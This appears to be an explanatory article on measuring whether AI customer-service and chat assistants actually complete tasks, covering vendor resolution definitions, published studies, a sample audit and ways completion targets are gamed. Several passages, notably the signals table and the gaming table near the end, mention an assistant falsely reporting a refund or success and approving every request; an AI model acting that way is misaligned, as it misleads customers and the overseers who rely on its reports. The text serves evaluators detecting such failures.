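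Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same main score on Harvey LAB-AA, 8.9% and 8.6%. Muse Spark 1.3's main problem is that it invents material facts, while GPT-6 Astra rarely invents any but misses more of what the rubric requires. A developer who saw only the main scores would not know which problem to work on.

Fixing one fault can also make the other worse. When Pham and colleagues rewarded a model only for supported sentences, groundedness rose but the answers became less useful. A team that tracks both measures would notice this trade-off.

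However, the two kinds of failure can have the same cause. Suppose the search misses the handbook paragraph on parental leave. The model may give the general rule, which is grounded but does not answer the employee's question, or invent a rule for parental leave, which is not grounded. Better search would fix both failures. The two scores show what is wrong with the answer, but the evaluator has to inspect the retrieved documents to find out why.

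Developers can also diagnose failures without a second score. The AI Consumer Index labels every criterion by type, such as price or compatibility, so developers can see what kinds of requirement a model fails. An evaluator could make "no unsupported claims" one criterion of a completion rubric and count how many answers fail it. This works if a judge checks every claim in the answer, not just the facts the rubric names, and if the evaluator publishes the completion rate with and without the criterion. For the 200 requests, the rate is 60% with the criterion and 65% without it, because 10 answers completed the task but made a claim the sources did not support.

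## Measuring completion in live use

In a test, someone writes the success criteria or the correct final records before the system runs, but real users supply neither. Most type a request, read the reply and leave, so a company has to infer from their behaviour or from later records whether the system completed the task.

### What each signal can mistake for success

The table applies the common signals to the customer whom the shop charged twice, and to other users where she does not fit.

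| Signal | Usual reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A thumbs up means success | She may believe a false report that the shop has refunded her |
| Silence | She got what she needed | She may have given up, or still be waiting for the money |
| Repeat contact | No second contact means success | She may have disputed the charge with her bank instead |
| Reopened case | A case that stays closed was resolved | She may have opened a new case or telephoned |
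| Rephrased question | No rephrasing means the first answer worked | She may have stopped trying |
| Handover | No handover means the assistant coped | She may not have found a way to reach a person |
| Copied or edited output | A manager who copies a memo can use it | He may have copied it to show a colleague the mistakes |
| Later record | A refund in the payment system means success | A member of staff may have made it after she telephoned |

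Most of these signals can also make a success look like a failure. A customer who makes contact again may be asking about a different order, and a handover to staff is the right outcome when only staff are allowed to issue the refund.

When a request should change something, such as issuing a refund, the later record of that change is the best signal because it does not depend on how the customer reacts. An employee's question about parental leave may leave no record, so the evaluator has to use a weaker signal or ask the employee. Signals also take time to appear. A customer who expects a refund within five to ten working days will probably be silent for the first three days, whether or not the agent issued it.

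If the user does write again, the next message helps in judging whether the previous reply satisfied them. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a program that judged users' satisfaction with a chatbot's reply had a balanced accuracy of about 75% without the user's next message and 95% with it. The gain was smaller on data from a deployed chatbot, whose users did not have to explain what was wrong with a bad reply, and the program's balanced F1 rose from 65 to 71.

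Many messages don't show whether the user is satisfied, so *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' messages to an AI assistant, uses three labels. Users count as satisfied if they give thanks or move smoothly to the next step, and as unsatisfied if they complain. If they paste in a new error without comment, the label is "cannot judge".

*WildFeedback* (2024) checked GPT-4 against expert labels at detecting signs of satisfaction in more than 500 messages. GPT-4's accuracy was 91.7%, and its precision and recall were both about 73%. Precision and recall are more informative here because, judging from these figures, only about 15% of the messages expressed satisfaction.

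### How support companies define a resolution

Intercom and Zendesk sell AI agents that answer customers, and both charge for each resolution, so how they define a resolution affects what their clients pay. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution by its agent, Fin, and recognises two kinds. A resolution is *confirmed* if the customer indicates that the answer was satisfactory, for example by writing "that helped". It is *assumed* if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help.

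Since May 2026, Zendesk has had a language model read a conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up. If the model concludes that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request, the case is a *verified resolution*. If not, it is a *contained resolution*, and Zendesk does not charge for it.

| What happens | Intercom | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes "that helped" and does not return | Confirmed resolution, with a charge | Verified resolution, with a charge, if the model agrees |
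| She leaves after an answer that looks adequate | Assumed resolution, with a charge | Verified resolution, with a charge |
| She leaves after an answer that looks inadequate | Assumed resolution, with a charge | Contained resolution, no charge |
| She asks for a person and reaches one | Escalation, no charge | Assisted escalation, no charge |

Zendesk's check is stricter than counting a user's silence as completion, but the model doing the check has only the text of the conversation. Advani's tests showed that judges working from a transcript are poor at detecting false success.

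Neither company uses "contained" or "resolved" to mean that the records are correct. A conversation usually counts as *contained* if the customer never reached a human, even if they left before getting an answer. Zendesk's term is narrower because its agent must have handled a meaningful request. Zendesk's 2024 pricing rules were looser in another way, because a conversation could count as resolved if a model judged the reply relevant and the customer clicked on a suggested help article and then did nothing for 72 hours.

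There is a good reason to count some silent customers, since many people who get what they need do not write back to confirm it. Intercom also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. But its rules count some doubtful cases:

- *The customer is frustrated and leaves.* Intercom counts an assumed resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person.
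- *The customer asks for a person, then gives up.* If the company has set Fin to collect information first and the customer does not supply it, Intercom still counts a resolution.
- *A member of staff steps in.* After a customer, bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, questioned the rule on Intercom's forum, the company corrected what it had told clients at an event. A reply from staff does not cancel the charge unless the customer asked for more help. Staff could therefore correct Fin's mistake before the customer noticed it, and Fin would get the credit.

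Intercom's own glossary sets a higher standard in *Autonomous Resolution*, where the agent must carry out the required actions and confirm the resolution with the customer. Zendesk acknowledges that the definition of a resolution "varies wildly" across the market, so a company comparing two products should ask which definition each advertised rate uses.

### Three rates from the same 1,000 conversations

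Suppose the shop's assistant has 1,000 conversations in a month, each with a real request.

| How the conversation ended | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The customer confirmed that the answer helped | 200 |
| The customer left after an answer, without comment | 430 |
| The customer left before getting an answer | 120 |
| The customer reached a person | 250 |

The shop can report any of three rates:

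- *Confirmed resolution:* 200 / 1,000 = 20%
- *Confirmed or assumed resolution:* (200 + 430) / 1,000 = 63%
- *Containment:* (200 + 430 + 120) / 1,000 = 75%

None of them is the completion rate, because some of the 200 customers who confirmed may have thanked the assistant for a refund it never made, and some of the 430 silent customers got what they wanted.

The rate can also change because the formula changes. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) says that its automated resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions and now includes contained ones too. If Zendesk's model verified 520 of the shop's 630 conversations that ended with an answer and no request for more help, the new formula would have raised the shop's rate from 52% to 63% without any change in the service. Zendesk told clients to expect an increase, and its dashboard shows the two kinds of resolution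 separately. It also applied the new categories to up to two years of past conversations so that clients can compare rates on the same basis, although charts copied into earlier reports would still show the old rate.

### Studies that classify real conversations

Microsoft and Anthropic have measured completion in much larger samples by having a model read each conversation. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied about 100,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. GPT-4o-mini summarised the user's task, explained in one sentence whether Copilot had completed it, and labelled it complete, partially complete or not complete, with only the first label counted as completion.

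The researchers also matched each conversation to standard work activities, then averaged the results for the occupations that involve those activities. Average completion ranged from 80% for arts, design and media occupations to 94% for building cleaning and grounds maintenance. The 94% means that Copilot usually gave people what they asked for in conversations about activities related to those jobs. These activities made up only a small part of the jobs.

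Tomlinson and colleagues checked the labels using another 100,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Activities with higher completion rates tended to have a larger share of positive ratings (the correlation was above 0.75), so the classifier can help identify which kinds of work go well. The correlation does not show that the overall completion rate is accurate, because a classifier that overestimated every activity's completion rate by ten percentage points would produce the same correlation.

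Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) later compared the labels with human judgement in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. They each labelled up to 300 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels. The sample had equal numbers of conversations for each of GPT-4o-mini's three labels, and they could skip any that were not in English.

| GPT-4o-mini's label | First annotator agreed | Second annotator agreed |
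|---|---|---|
| Completed | 60 of 78 | 79 of 83 |
| Partially completed | 20 of 87 | 15 of 92 |
| Not completed | 55 of 93 | 13 of 98 |

The annotators agreed with each other on only 62% of conversations (κ = 0.25). They agreed with the model on 52% and 39% (κ = 0.29 and 0.12). The model labels most WildChat conversations as completed, so the researchers estimate that agreement would be higher across the whole collection, at 72% and 81%.

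The two annotators disagreed mostly about conversations without a definite task. When a user typed "Hi" and the model asked how it could help, one annotator called the task completed and the other did not. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat the measure partly as a sign of how concrete the user's request was. An evaluator can avoid this problem by removing conversations without a task before calculating the completion rate.

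Microsoft has since applied the measure to 105,000 workplace conversations with M365 Copilot from February 2026 (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI in the Enterprise*). The researchers relied on the 2025 study for validation. They could not check the labels by hand because, for privacy reasons, nobody could read the conversations.

Anthropic used a similar measure in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude judge whether it had succeeded in about a million conversations from November 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The success rate was 67% overall, 61% for software development and 78% for managing personal life. The rate was 49% in a separate sample of requests sent through the API, which developers use to build Claude into other software. The researchers suggest that Claude.ai users do better because they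 can clarify and correct as they go. The judge also had less context for some API requests, because each record contained only one request and one reply, even when it came from the middle of a longer session.

The validation was limited. For Claude.ai, the team compared the labels with a researcher's judgement on a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. Answers to a simple question about success matched human ratings better than answers to a more detailed one. Appel and colleagues describe their measures as accurate in direction but not exact, so the gap between personal and software tasks is better evidence than the 67% figure. Claude was also judging its own work, which can inflate scores.

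In 2026, Intercom also reported 67% as the average resolution rate of the more than 7,000 teams that use Fin. The match with Anthropic's figure is a coincidence. Anthropic measured the share of conversations that a model judged successful, while Intercom also counts a conversation as resolved if the customer left after an answer without asking for more help.

A change in who uses the system can also change the completion rate. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing the same kinds of task, and about 4 after further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country. Long-term users may have learned to write better requests, but users who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude before six months.

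Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users over time and found that completion rose by at most 2% as each person gained experience. The rise across all users was about three times as large, mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. A company whose completion rate is rising should therefore check whether it has also risen for the same users and the same types of request.

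All these studies use the transcript to judge completion. This is reasonable when the user wants an explanation, since the transcript contains it, but the method is weaker for agents. In June, Anthropic (2026) noted that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks carried out by agents, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

### A small audit

A company can find out how far to trust its automatic signal by checking a few hundred conversations by hand. Salesforce employs evaluation managers for similar work. According to Stauber, a director there, they assess whether its help agent's answers are relevant, correct and complete. An audit of completion also has to find out what happened after the conversation.

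1. Choose a month that ended long enough ago for the outcomes to appear. For refunds that take ten working days, that means at least two weeks. Export each conversation with its times, its resolution status, the number of times it reopened and any replies from staff. A post on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, recommends adding seven days on each side of the month, which helps to catch customers who return just after it ends.

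2. Sort the conversations by type of request and draw a random sample of each type. Include conversations that the signal counted as failures, because some of those customers may have got what they wanted.

3. Write success criteria for each type, then recover the outcome from the records. The person checking should not see the automatic verdict. For a refund, the payment system shows whether the money went to the right card, and the log shows whether the assistant or a member of staff sent it. Search for the customer in telephone and email records too, since a repeat contact may not appear in the chat system.

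4. Contact some of the users, especially where no record exists. "Has the refund reached your card?" is a better question than "Were you satisfied?", because it asks about the outcome. Report how many people replied. If 30 of 60 reply and 24 of them have what they needed, the rate among those who replied is 80%, but the rate for all 60 could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

5. Give justified handovers and refusals their own category, then compare the outcomes with the automatic signal.

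Suppose the shop's software counted 630 of its 1,000 conversations as resolved, including both confirmed and assumed resolutions. The shop then checks 240 of the 1,000. "Completed" here means that the assistant did the task without help from staff.

| Group | Conversations | Checked | Completed | Estimated total completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as resolved: questions about orders | 350 | 60 | 54 | 315 |
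| Counted as resolved: refunds | 180 | 60 | 27 | 81 |
| Counted as resolved: account changes | 100 | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| Not counted as resolved | 370 | 60 | 6 | 37 |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | 123 | 493 |

The estimated completion rate is 49%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, while the reported resolution rate is 63%. The software counted about 174 conversations as resolved although the assistant had not completed the task, and 99 of them were about refunds. It also missed about 37 completed tasks, such as a refund the assistant made just before the customer asked to speak to a person.

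The estimate has to weight each group by its size because the shop checked as many account changes as questions about orders, although questions were more than three times as common. In the three groups that the software counted as resolved, 117 of the 180 checked tasks were complete (65%). Weighting raises the estimate to 456 of 630 (72%).

The shop can use the same sample to correct later rates for the signal's errors, with the method described earlier for model judges. It should repeat the audit when the assistant, the policy or the mix of requests changes.

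### How a completion target can be gamed

A team with a target for resolution or containment can meet it without helping any more customers. Suppose the shop hides the link for contacting a person, and 100 of the 250 customers who would have used it give up after an unhelpful answer. Containment rises from 75% to 85% and the resolution rate from 63% to 73%, but the assistant has completed no more tasks. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a designer tests several page layouts and keeps the one with the highest resolution rate.

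Each of these tactics affects something else that the company can measure.

| How the rate can rise without better service | Companion measure |
|---|---|
| Make it hard to reach a person | Share of customers who ask for a person and reach one, and how long it takes |
| Ask for more details until the customer gives up | Share who leave after a request for information |
| Tell the customer to do the work, such as filling in a form | The customer's time and number of steps, and whether the change appears in the records |
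| Close cases after a short silence | Repeat contacts within 30 days, by any channel |
| Send difficult requests elsewhere before counting starts | Share of all requests that the assistant handles |
| Report success regardless of the outcome | Agreement between closing messages and records |
| Approve whatever the customer asks for | Refunds and account changes that break policy |

The rate at which an assistant asks for more details is hard to judge on its own, because the assistant often needs an order number or proof of identity. The evaluator can check whether the company already had the information and whether the assistant used it. If customers have to type in an order number that the assistant could have looked up, or repeat it to a member of staff after giving it to the assistant, the extra step only adds work for them.

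Granting every request is the hardest tactic to detect from customers' behaviour. An assistant that refunds everyone who complains will have high ratings and few repeat contacts, and the payment system will show that every refund arrived. The audit therefore has to check whether each customer was entitled to the refund as well as whether it arrived.
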